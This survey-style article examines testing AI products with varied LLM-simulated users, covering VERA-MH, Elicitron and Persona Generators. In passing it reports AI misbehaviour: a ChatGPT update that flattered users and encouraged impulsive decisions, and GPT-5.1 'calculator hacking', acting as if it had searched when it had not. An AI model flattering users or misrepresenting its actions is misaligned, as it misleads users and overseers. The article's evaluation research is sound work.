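# Using varied simulated users to find unforeseen failures in AI products, and the limits of the method

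## What simulated users are and why testers want varied ones

A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a particular person using a product. Companies that build chatbots, shopping assistants and other AI products have simulated users try them before real customers do, often a hundred or more at a time, each with its own background, aims and way of talking. The companies hope that a varied enough group will run into problems that nobody on the development team thought to check for.

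*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one such problem. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre (the normal maximum is 7.3), and he spent three weeks in hospital, at first with paranoia and hallucinations.

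The physicians never saw his chat log, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That answer might be fine for someone mixing a cleaning product, but it is dangerous for someone who plans to eat the substitute. Very few people set out to remove chloride from their diet, so a tester's file of nutrition questions would surely have plenty about sodium but probably none about replacing chloride.

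### The procedure in four steps

To test with simulated users, testers write personas, have a model play them, let them use the target system (the AI product under test), and judge the results. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, a safety test for chatbots that people turn to for mental health support. The test covers only how a chatbot responds to users who may be suicidal.

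A persona is a written description of the person the model plays. Belli and colleagues made 100 personas. Clinicians decided how many would be at each level of suicide risk, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk, and 10 at no risk as a control group. The other characteristics, such as age, financial stress and social isolation, were then chosen at random. GPT-5.2 wrote biographical details, and clinicians checked the finished set.

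Next, a language model receives a persona and instructions to talk as that person would. Making it sound like a real person is difficult. Early versions of the VERA-MH users wrote grammatical messages of several paragraphs, sometimes put their states of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team added instructions on style and told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer, after which many left in apparent frustration.

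The simulated user and the target system now exchange unscripted messages. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, of at most 30 turns each, which makes 200 conversations per chatbot. People could play the personas instead, but that is expensive at scale, and asking someone to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions. For commercial testing, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* that recruiting people with the right job or illness is slow. Trying out an unproven design on existing customers can also damage the relationship with them.

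Finally, a language model called the judge reads each conversation and decides whether the chatbot's responses count as failures. The VERA-MH judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, or pointed the user towards human help. Practising clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge agreed with clinicians at least that well.

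Because testers control the persona, they can change the user and keep the rest of the test the same. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 806 tasks in six areas, including health, coding and travel. The assistant never sees the persona. In five of the six areas, all the simulated users on a given task also start from the same opening question and first reply, so later differences come from the user or from chance. Tests of 20 language models showed, as tests with one cooperative user would not have, that doing the task well did not reliably correlate with meeting the needs a particular user had expressed, such as a wish for simpler terms.

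Testing with simulated users overlaps with red-teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour. A red-teamer can use a persona to come up with new attacks. But most simulated users are not attackers, and the man with the bromide wasn't one either, because he was trying to eat better.

### Failures on the list and failures off it

A test case pairs an input with some idea of what a wrong answer would look like, so whoever writes one must already have imagined the failure. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi, 2026) argues that test cases prepared in advance for interview chatbots catch issues "within the expected scope", while diverse users expose problems outside it. Adding more test cases mostly covers topics the testers have already thought of in more detail, so a longer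 list of questions about sodium would still include none about chloride.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known gap of this kind. In April 2025 the company updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested it for mathematics, coding, personality and safety, among other things, and had tried it with a small number of real users. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

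"Unforeseen" is a slightly strong word for this case, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while. In the narrower sense that matters for testing, a harm is unanticipated if it falls outside the categories the testers wrote down beforehand, even if a colleague had been worrying about it.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query has one chance in 100,000 of producing some failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while a million real queries are almost certain to. To bridge part of this gap, Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the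 riskiest queries to larger numbers. When they forecast misuse risk for 90,000 queries from only 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method needs a named behaviour to start from, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so it does not identify new kinds of failure.

Simulated users might reveal failures that testers haven't listed, because the model fills in details the tester never wrote. A model playing someone who studied nutrition, distils his own water and distrusts standard advice may ask about chloride even if no tester thought of the question. Someone still has to notice the bad answer, though. The VERA-MH judge's questions cover only suicide risk, so they would miss terrible advice on a tax debt given to a persona under financial stress. Finding unlisted failures takes both unusual users and an open-ended reading of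 the conversations, by a person or by a model told to report anything odd.

### Matching the public or covering it

How should a tester choose the people to simulate? Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, contrast two aims. Density matching means building a simulated population whose traits occur as often as they do among real people. Support coverage means building one that includes every kind of person who might occur, however rare. (In statistics the support of a distribution is the set of values that can turn up at all.)

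If one person in a thousand has a trait, a panel of 100 simulated users drawn at random to mirror the public has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of including nobody with it. The panel would need about 3,000 members for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Proportional quotas do not help, because the quota for this trait on a panel of 100 would be 0.1, which rounds down to zero. A tester who aims for support coverage deliberately includes a user with the trait.

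Paglieri and colleagues argue that in many stress tests the critical failures come from rare users with extreme behaviour, and that density matching gives those users little weight because they are so few. That seems right for the bromide case, but it is less clear that density matching is bad at finding unforeseen failures in general. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a very pure form of it at OpenAI, using real users' messages instead of simulated ones. They took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an automated audit to search the replies for misbehaviour that was not yet on the company's list. Run after the fact, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a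 calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

Calculator hacking was fairly common, however. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent, the same as in the panel of 100, because the ratio is the same.

Support coverage also makes failure rates misleading. If the one persona with the rare trait is the only one of the 100 to hit a failure, the test shows a rate of 1 per cent, when the rate among the public would be nearer 0.1 per cent. Paglieri and colleagues reply that a tester can always resample a population with full coverage to match the real one. This works only if the tester knows how common each kind of person is, and for odd traits testers often don't. In practice, testers choose the mix of personas to suit the question.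 Zhu and colleagues sometimes set proportions from population data and sometimes over-represent people facing particular difficulties, such as poor access to care. They caution that the panels built the second way do not estimate population proportions. VERA-MH deliberately over-represents people at high risk of suicide, who make up 30 of its 100 personas.

Testers can't cover every possible kind of user. Twenty yes-or-no traits already combine in more than a million ways, so someone has to list the traits that matter, and that list is limited to what they think of. *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image-design software. Tools that vary an image along dimensions taken from the designer's own input reveal "known unknowns", but never what the designer hadn't thought to look for.

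### Getting variety out of one model

One language model usually plays all the simulated users, and language models are prone to mode collapse, which means they give a narrow range of typical answers even when asked for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes this as a side effect of post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model more capable and safer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss of variety through successive versions of Olmo 3, an openly published family of models, and found that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead too varied on some datasets. With personas, though, the usual problem is too little variety. Paglieri and colleagues found that asking a model for diverse personas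 typically produces ones clustered around stereotypes.

To check for this, testers need a way to measure variety, and many use embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. A set of personas counts as diverse if their embeddings lie far apart. But texts with similar meanings can carry very different risks. A question about replacing chloride in a cleaning product might well lie close to one about replacing it in food, even though a bad answer to the food question could put the user in the hospital.

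Simpler measures of variety have problems too, because one can rise while another falls. Nakano and colleagues started with ten handwritten personas for a chatbot that interviews people about travel, then had GPT-4o write 100 new ones, half of them rambling talkers and half terse. The number of distinct words was 18,556 with the new personas, up from 15,747 when the original ten were reused. But the ramblers also talked much more, so distinct words fell from 37 to 34 per cent of all words.

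### Social Simulacra and the questions it left

Researchers were using simulated users to evaluate dialogue systems in the 1990s, before today's language models existed. The idea of filling a whole product with them to see what its designers had not intended owes much to *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022). Designers gave its tool, SimReddit, the purpose and rules of a planned online community and about ten example members. GPT-3 expanded the ten into 1,000 personas and wrote posts and replies for them, including trolling. Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online communities tried the tool, and all reported something unexpected. One had planned a listing of events in Pittsburgh and found simulated members looking for friends to go sightseeing with. Another had banned misinformation from a forum on international affairs, saw a slanted post about Russian troops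 in Ukraine, and realised that troll farms could still be a problem. Fifteen revised their designs. The study ended with interviews rather than live communities, so it does not show whether real members would have done the same things.

Park and colleagues also noted that a designer who has read many generated problems may become falsely confident that there are no others. Choi and colleagues give a reason for this concern, since their simulated groups reproduced only part of the diversity of comparable human groups. Nakano and colleagues measured how varied the users' utterances were instead of counting faults in the chatbots they tested. They called this "a second-best approach" and assumed that more varied utterances would uncover more faults.

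Later projects applied the idea to other kinds of work. Elicitron, for example, looks for product needs that designers did not expect. All of these projects face two questions. The first is whether a more varied set of simulated users finds more kinds of failure or only more examples of the same kinds. The second is how a tester would know what the whole set had missed.

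## Elicitron: simulated users and unmet product needs

The practice of writing each simulated user with the earlier ones in view goes back largely to *Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024). The team, at the design-software company Autodesk's research group, Autodesk Research, had GPT-4-Turbo play dozens of campers and interviewed each of them about the tent they wanted. They hoped to automate requirements elicitation, the early stage of product development in which designers find out what users need.

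Designers usually look for user needs through interviews, focus groups and prototypes. These methods bring out direct needs, such as a lighter tent, more easily than latent needs, which users don't state unprompted and designers don't expect. Though a latent need isn't a fault in the product, designers miss it for much the same reason that testers miss an unanticipated harm: nobody pictured the person or situation that would reveal it.

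### One camper from start to finish

Elicitron works in four stages. In the first, the model writes a persona with a name, a short description and a reason for including this person. Researchers can also write personas by hand, as they did for a camper called "Elderly with arthritis".

In the second stage, the simulated user describes trying out the product. The model has no tent or picture of one to work from, so it makes up the whole experience. It divides each step into an action, an observation and a challenge. The camper with arthritis tries the zip at the entrance (action), finds it too small to grip (observation) and struggles to open and close the tent (challenge). Joining the poles and stretching the fabric over them makes the pain worse. The camper can't hammer in the stakes, so the tent would be dangerous in wind, and at the end needs help to roll it tightly enough to fit back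 into its bag.

The model then answers 12 interview questions. The first is about the ideal tent, and each of the others covers one aspect: size, shape, weight, material, safety, durability, aesthetics, ergonomics, cost, setup or transport. The model has the imagined experience and its earlier replies in its context when it answers, which Ataei and colleagues hoped would make the answers less generic. The camper asked for large zips that are easy to grip, poles that click together and stakes that twist into the ground. For setup, the camper proposed a tent that springs open when it comes out of the bag.

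Finally, a person or a model decides which of these wishes are latent needs. Ataei and colleagues took their rule from an earlier study of human campers. A need counts as latent if it would change the design significantly and falls outside the 11 aspects in the questions, or if it shows an innovative insight into the product or its use. Setup is one of the 11 aspects, so the self-opening tent could qualify only as an innovative insight. Whether it does is debatable, since shops already sell pop-up tents, and Ataei and colleagues print the answer without saying whether it was labelled latent. Other simulated users gave clearer examples. One with poor eyesight wanted a floor that slopes gently towards the door, with a tactile path leading out. A hunter who pitches the tent in the dark wanted small lights that come on in sequence to show which part to fit next.

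Whoever describes a simulated user as "elderly with arthritis" already suspects that hands will be the problem. The model usefully identified the stakes and the storage bag as parts of a tent where hands matter, but the researchers had already supplied the arthritis themselves.

### Three ways to write twenty personas

For their first experiment, Ataei and colleagues left the personas to the model and compared three ways of asking for them.

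In parallel generation, the program sends 20 separate requests, each for one persona. This is fast, but no request includes the other personas, so the model can easily write nearly the same one several times.

Filtered parallel generation is meant to correct this after the personas are generated. The program can start with more personas than it needs. It converts them to embeddings, groups similar ones with k-means clustering, and keeps one from each group.

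In serial generation, the program asks for all 20 personas in a single request. The model writes each persona with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Serial generation takes longer, and in early 2024 the limit on a model's output allowed only about 20 personas per request.

Each method produced 20 simulated users, and all 60 answered the interview questions. Ataei and colleagues then sorted the personas into four groups by their embeddings and had the model name each group. Three of the groups covered adventure and exploration, family camping, and general outdoor recreation. The fourth, service and conservation, contained soldiers, aid workers and field researchers. All of its members came from serial generation, and the two parallel methods produced none.

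An aid worker may live in a tent for months, so a designer would want to know about this gap. The gap is also the study's most concrete evidence that serial generation finds more kinds of people. That evidence would be stronger if readers could see which personas the parallel methods produced. The published scatter plots label the points for all three methods with the same 20 names, including "Military Personnel" and "Humanitarian Worker", and the study gives a full list of automatic personas from this experiment only for the serial method.

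### Measuring the spread

Ataei and colleagues also made embeddings of the persona descriptions and of the answers to each of the 12 questions, which gave 13 sets of 20 points for every method. They then used three measures to quantify how spread out the points were.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull's volume measures how much space the points enclose, although a single outlying persona can increase it a good deal.

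The mean distance to centroid is the average distance from each point to the centroid, which is the average position of all the points.

The silhouette score measures how neatly points fall into clusters. For one point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), so a point with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 scores 0.5. The score for the whole set is the average over all points. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean overlapping clusters. Ataei and colleagues took a low score as a sign that the personas were varied rather than bunched together. This inference is weak because the score depends only on ratios of distances, so twenty nearly identical personas could score as low as twenty very different ones.

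The averages over the 13 sets were as follows.

| Method | Hull volume | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0.868 | 0.620 |
| Filtered parallel | 0.363 | 0.562 |
| Parallel | 0.267 | 0.547 |

Serial generation also had the lowest silhouette scores, with no clear difference between the other two methods. It ranked first in all 13 sets on both measures in the table, though sometimes by very little. For the answers about safety, its distance to centroid was 0.5845, compared with 0.5844 for filtered parallel generation. The gap between serial and plain parallel generation was wider for the persona descriptions than for any set of answers. Some of the variety among the users seems not to have carried over into their answers about tents.

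Filtering helped a little on average. But it reduced the hull volume of the persona descriptions from 0.098 to 0.081, even though it selected on those descriptions.

These results come from one population per method. Another run might produce a less varied set of 20 users, so without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of the difference between methods is due to chance.

### How twenty points can have a volume

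Another problem is that the hull of 20 personas has a volume of exactly zero in the full embedding space, whichever method generated them. Ataei and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, which turns each text into 1,536 numbers, so each persona is a point in 1,536 dimensions. Twenty points can span at most 19 dimensions, and their hull is flat in all the others, just as a triangle drawn between three points in a room has an area but no volume.

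To get a nonzero volume, the team must have either reduced the embeddings to 19 dimensions or fewer before computing the hull, or measured the 19-dimensional volume of the flat shape. They say only that they computed the volumes from the embeddings and normalised them to run from 0 to 1, and they don't give the formula. They describe using t-SNE, a method for reducing dimensions, but only to draw the scatter plots.

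The number of dimensions affects how large a difference in hull volume appears. If every point in one set lies 13 per cent further from the centre than its counterpart in another, the hull volume is 44 per cent larger in three dimensions (1.13^3) but about ten times as large in 19 dimensions (1.13^19). The threefold advantage of serial generation in hull volume may therefore reflect a fairly modest difference in spread. The order of the three methods is probably right, since the distance to centroid gives the same order and does not have this problem, but the sizes of the gaps in hull volume mean very little.

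### Counting latent needs

In the second experiment, Ataei and colleagues examined latent needs rather than variety, comparing three sets of 20 simulated users. The model wrote the first set of personas serially with no further guidance. It also wrote the second set serially, but with a steering prompt that described a typical camper (a healthy weekend camper aged 15 to 30, in warm and sunny weather) and told it to create non-typical users. The researchers wrote the third set by hand and made every user extreme in some way. This set includes the camper with arthritis, a wheelchair user, a jungle trekker and an ultramarathon runner.

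Two raters labelled the latent needs in the interviews. In the fifth of the material that both raters read, they agreed on 109 needs. One rater alone marked another 21, and the other alone marked another 24. That is decent agreement for such a subjective judgement.

The unguided personas averaged 8.8 latent needs each, the steered ones 9.9 and the handwritten ones 10.9. The handwritten set differed significantly from the unguided set but not from the steered one. Ataei and colleagues conclude that a good steering prompt can replace writing extreme users by hand, which goes a bit too far. They report no test of the steered set against the unguided one, but their means and standard deviations give a *t* of about 1.0, and statistical significance would take about 2.0. With 20 users per set, the steering prompt might have closed half the gap between the unguided and handwritten sets or done nothing.

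Reading interviews for latent needs is slow, so the team also tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could do the labelling. They took 20 needs that the raters had called latent and 20 that they had not. When asked only whether each need was latent, the model found 16 of the 20 latent needs and wrongly labelled 6 of the others as latent. With the raters' rule in the prompt, it found 17 and made no false identifications. When it also reasoned step by step, it found 19 and made 1 false identification. This is a good result on a small, evenly balanced set. It shows that the model can apply the raters' rule, but not that it can predict what campers want.

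### The comparison with people

Ataei and colleagues report that all three sets of simulated users produced more latent needs per user than real people did. The real people came from a 2007 study by Joseph Lin and Carolyn Seepersad at the University of Texas at Austin. Saunders (2010) describes the study in *The Effects of Empathic Experience Design Techniques on Product Design Innovation*, a thesis that Seepersad supervised. Twenty people took part. In ordinary interviews, they commented on a tent while they put it up. In "empathic lead user" interviews, they did the same in the dark while wearing oven mitts, to simulate camping with cold or impaired hands. The empathic interviews revealed five times as many latent needs as the ordinary ones.

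Lin and Seepersad published average counts but not how much individuals varied around them, so Ataei and colleagues could not test whether the difference between simulated and real campers was larger than chance would produce.

A significance test would have been of little use anyway, because the two groups answered different questions. Ataei and colleagues reworded the interview to draw out specific needs. For each of the 11 aspects, they asked the simulated users for their needs and "any innovative insights to address those needs". Innovative insights count as latent needs under the labelling rule, so the interviewer asked each simulated user 11 times for what the raters were counting. Each user supplied a little under one per question.

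The 2007 questions may have been worded less neutrally than those in the thesis's follow-up study, but the follow-up gives an idea of the contrast. Saunders asked questions such as "What did you think of the setup process?" and tried not to encourage one type of comment over another. The 24 participants averaged about 3.6 latent needs each, well below Elicitron's figures, though the two studies defined latent needs slightly differently. Saunders counted a need as latent if it implied an unexpected design change, asked for a feature that commonly available products lacked, or fitted none of the other categories.

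Another reason Saunders repeated the study was that in 2007 the interview in the dark always came last, after the same people had already handled the tent in the light. The extra needs might have come partly from having had more time to think. In the follow-up, each person did only one kind of interview. The dark and the oven mitts still brought out more latent needs, but about 2.5 times as many instead of five times. If the order of interviews can make that much difference, asking for innovative ideas in nearly every question could easily make as much.

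### Variety and latent needs

Ataei and colleagues never tested whether more varied simulated users reveal more latent needs. In the first experiment they measured variety but did not count needs. In the second they counted needs, but both of the automatic sets came from serial generation, so there was no less varied set to compare them with. The comparison would have taken little extra work, because all 60 simulated users in the first experiment had already answered the same 12 questions and the raters only needed to label the 40 interviews from the parallel methods.

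The second experiment did vary how extreme the users' circumstances were, and that seems to have made the difference. Some of the unguided personas sound distinctive but camp much like anyone else. The high school teacher produced 4 latent needs and the eco-tourism entrepreneur 3, against an average of 8.8 for their set. Ataei and colleagues explain that these are unusual types of user who are not in unusual conditions. The entrepreneur's odd job would raise a diversity score computed from persona descriptions, even though the job doesn't affect how anyone pitches a tent. Testers may therefore find it more useful to vary users' circumstances than their identities.

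The human follow-up supports the same conclusion but also shows a limitation. Saunders found that the latent needs people reported closely matched the conditions they had worked in. Only people who had worked in the dark asked for pole clips that glow or that they could recognise by touch. But while putting up the tent, they mentioned fewer topics (3.7 of the nine categories, against 5.8 in normal light), and none of them commented on how it looked. Extreme conditions can expose unusual problems while hiding ordinary ones, so a panel made up only of extreme users would miss some ordinary problems.

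Ataei and colleagues report the average number of latent needs per simulated user, not the number of different needs across the whole set. If all 20 users had asked for a tent that opens by itself, that would have added 20 to the total. A higher average could therefore mean more kinds of need or the same few needs repeated, and a designer looking for the unexpected cares mostly about the number of kinds.

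No one asked real campers whether they had these needs, either, and Ataei and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The labelling rule favours new ideas, but an idea can be new because nobody wants it. Saunders warned that some latent needs from the human interviews were too niche to help a redesign, even though those came from people who had handled a tent. The whole second experiment cost about $2.40 in model fees, so Elicitron is clearly a cheap way to get suggestions, but it is much less clear how many of them are good.

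### Elicitron as a baseline

Later researchers picked up Elicitron's diversity scores along with its method. In *iReDev*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a one-line software idea, such as "I need a shopping website", into a full specification. Six specialised agents share the work, including one that plays the end user, one that interviews that user, and one that plays the person who installs and runs the software. The team gave each agent professional knowledge from books and past projects.

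In a comparison on ten small software projects, iReDev produced more varied lists of user requirements than Elicitron. Elicitron ran with ten simulated users for each project, while iReDev used a small team of specialists, only one of which played the end user. iReDev averaged 0.47 on hull volume and 0.62 on distance to centroid, compared with 0.32 and 0.55 for Elicitron, and it scored higher on every project. A single plain request to GPT-4 averaged only 0.13 and 0.40, so Elicitron's simulated users apparently added something.

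Jin and colleagues scored the requirements lists on diversity alone, so it is unknown whether this list was better. A list could have scored higher by including requirements that no user of a shopping website would have. They compared the later documents, the diagrams and specifications, with reference versions that the first author had written by hand. They also had reference versions of the requirements lists, but report no comparison with them.

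### Simulated users beside the people they imitate

Elicitron was not tested by asking real people and their simulated counterparts about the same product. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) ran this test at Adobe Research with 51 American office workers. Each worker answered questions about their job in a recorded interview designed to take 90 minutes. The researchers then built a simulated version of each person, in which GPT-4o looked up relevant parts of the interview before it answered. The workers and their simulated versions judged the same four ideas for AI products, including an assistant that turns documents into interactive audio. The workers judged the ideas again three days later to measure how consistent their own answers were.

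The simulated versions were poor stand-ins for individuals. When people rated a second time, they repeated their own rating exactly in 45 per cent of cases, while their simulated versions matched them in 30 per cent. Simulated users given no information about the person matched in 26 per cent, a difference from the simulated versions that was not statistically significant.

The interview-based simulated users did better as a group. Wang and Siu measured how far, on average, the simulated ratings would have to move along the scale to reproduce the spread of the human ones. On the seven-point questions, the interview-based users were 0.23 points off, not much more than the 0.18 between the workers' own two sessions. Simulated users with only basic facts, such as a job title, were 0.39 points off, and those with no information were 1.06 points off because they gave nearly everything a 6. When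 asked to rate from 0 to 10 whether they would recommend the product, even the interview-based users were 0.49 points off, against 0.21 for the workers themselves. Elicitron's personas are short descriptions not based on interviews, so they probably resemble the users with basic facts more than the interview-based ones.

The written comments on the audio assistant matter more for finding unforeseen problems. People and simulated users raised the same broad themes. Both liked the idea of listening to long documents on the way to work, and both worried about accuracy and privacy. But about 30 per cent of the people rejected the product outright, while only one simulated user came close to doing so. The people were not hostile to AI, since more than three quarters of them had a positive view of AI tools for documents and none had a very negative one.

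People rejected the product for specific reasons. One did most of their work on a computer and saw no use for a phone-only tool. Another did not like audiobooks. Others worried about mispronounced medical terms or wrong ratios in a financial report, whereas the simulated users tended to ask for "strong security measures". Some people did not understand how the product was supposed to work, but the simulated users always understood it. Even when the simulated users criticized the product, they usually suggested an improvement.

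GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Wang and Siu expect better models and better-designed agents to narrow the gap. Their simulated users would have been a reasonable way to rank the four ideas before paying for more research, but a bad way to find out that nearly a third of customers did not want one of them or that the explanation on the screen was confusing. Elicitron's interview made this kind of discovery even less likely, because it began by asking what the user would look for when buying an ideal tent, and no question gave the camper an obvious chance to say they would rather stay in a hotel.

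## Persona Generators: evolving code that writes varied populations

The Elicitron team compared three ways of asking a model for personas. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this kind of search. A language model rewrote the persona-writing program over hundreds of rounds, and the search kept the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires. The finished program, called a Persona Generator, takes a short description of a situation and returns as many personas as a tester wants. The search is slow and expensive, but testers can then reuse the program on new products at little cost.

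### The case for rare users

Paglieri and colleagues prefer support coverage to density matching because they expect rare users to cause the critical failures. They warn that testing with a population of typical users can make a product look more robust than it is. Their example is a mental health chatbot, which has to cope with the rare user who has severe symptoms and also distrusts it. They say existing data on people lean towards Western, educated, well-off people and agreeable personalities. For a technology that nobody has used yet, there is no real population to match.

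One of their baselines, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), illustrates how easily density matching misses the distrustful patient. It is a dataset of 100,000 persona records that follow US census figures. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains that each persona gets a score on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores come from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores of 65 or more count as very high and scores below 35 as very low, so each label applies to about 7 per cent of personas on any given trait. If the traits vary independently, about one persona in 220 is both very high in neuroticism and very low in agreeableness. A random sample of 25 has an 11 per cent chance of including one.

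Paglieri and colleagues do not test whether rare users cause most of the critical failures. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) comes closer. It defines rare requests, such as questions about niche fee rules, as the least frequent 20 per cent in real customer-service conversations. On those requests, the same customer-service agent gave lower-rated answers to the paper's simulated users than to those from other simulators. But this comparison is between simulators, so it does not show whether rare requests lead to worse answers than common ones.

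Past conversations are also a limited guide, since they can't contain a request that no customer has made yet. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) mentions stress tests with rare or adversarial inputs as something real data don't capture well. This gap is the best reason to want support coverage, even if common users turn out to cause plenty of failures too.

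### From a short description to a set of points

The method begins with a questionnaire. A person or a model writes a very short description of a situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro expands it, proposes two or three axes along which people might differ, and writes statements for each axis, to be answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The prompt includes four established psychological tests as examples. Paglieri and colleagues made 50 questionnaires this way, on subjects ranging from wearable health devices to chivalry at Camelot, and held back ten for the final test.

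One of the ten is about people in 2035, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is taking over nearly all office work. Its two axes are how much threat and how much opportunity a person sees in AGI.

The generator has two stages. It first places every persona on the axes and writes a brief outline of each. This first stage largely determines how varied the population is. A language model then expands the outlines into full descriptions in parallel. One finished persona, Elias, is a former union electrician who lost his work to automation five years ago and looks for protests to join. His description includes a threat score of 0.91 and an opportunity score of 0.23.

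Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, writes the personas and also plays them. For each statement, it works through what kind of situation this is, what kind of person Elias is, and what a person like Elias would do. The program clears the simulated user's memory after every question so earlier answers do not influence later ones.

Averaging the answers on each axis turns each persona into a point. Suppose Elias answers 5, 5, 4 and 5 to four of the threat statements, and answers 1 to the statement that society will adapt smoothly. The last answer is reverse-scored as a 5, so his threat score is 4.8. If his opportunity answers average 1.4, his point is (4.8, 1.4).

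Paglieri and colleagues write the goal of the search as

φ* = argmax_φ E[ M( Ψ( G_φ(c, D, N), I ) ) ]

In the formula, the generator G runs the code φ, taking as input the context c, the axes D and the number of personas N. In the simulation Ψ, the personas respond to the statements I, and each persona's responses are turned into a point. M measures how well the points are spread, and E averages this over questionnaires. The search is for the code with the highest average. M is actually six separate scores, so one program can be best on coverage and another on distance.

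### Six scores for four personas

A small example shows why Paglieri and colleagues use six scores. Each persona is a point in a square whose two axes run from 1 to 5, and there are three sets of four personas. The first set is near the middle, at 2.5 or 3.5 on each axis. The second is spread evenly across the square, at 2 or 4, and the third is in the corners, at 1 or 5.

Coverage is the share of the square that lies within a fixed radius of at least one persona. Paglieri and colleagues estimate it by scattering 10,000 random points and counting how many are close enough. To choose the radius, they generate ideal populations of the same size with quasi-random sampling, which fills a space more evenly than ordinary random sampling, and pick the one at which an ideal population would cover 99 per cent of the square. In this example the radius is 1.4.

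Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no personas, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Average pairwise distance is the mean distance between two personas. Minimum pairwise distance is the distance between the closest two, and a very low value means they are near-duplicates. The fifth score is convex hull volume, which Elicitron also used, but in an embedding space. It is easier to interpret here because the space has only two or three dimensions.

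| Four personas | Coverage | Hull (share of square) | Dispersion | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the middle | 0.79 | 0.06 | 2.12 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Evenly placed | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 2.28 | 2 |
| In the corners | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4 |

The corner set does much better on hull volume and both distances, but it leaves the middle of the square empty. The middle set has twice the corner set's coverage, yet nobody in it has a strong opinion. A search that rewarded only one of these scores could produce a poor population.

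The sixth score, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the population departs from an even spread. In a simple version, a tester divides the square into regions and sums p × log(p/q) over them, where p is the share of personas in a region and q is the share an even spread would put there. If the regions are the four quarters of the square, all three sets have a divergence of 0 because each has one persona in every quarter. If all four personas were in the same quarter, the divergence would be log 4, or about 1.39.

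These scores reward a generator for filling the whole square, including regions where the combination of opinions may not occur in anyone, so an even spread is not quite the same as support coverage.

### Five hundred rounds of rewriting

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that rewrites the generator. AlphaEvolve imitates natural selection with computer programs. A language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

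Persona Generators used Gemini 2.5 Pro to alter the code and questionnaires to score each new version. Each version wrote 25 personas for each of 40 questionnaires, producing 1,000 personas and 10,000 answers. The search ran for 500 iterations on ten separate "islands". Each island kept its best program for each of the six scores, so up to 60 programs survived at a time. About every 100 iterations, copies of programs from the best islands replaced those on the worst.

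Each time Gemini altered a program, it also received an instruction picked at random from a list. One instruction was to create personas at the extreme ends of the axes, and another was to come up with an idea that nobody else would think of. Paglieri and colleagues note that some of the evolved programs follow the structure of these instructions, so the search was less open-ended than it sounds.

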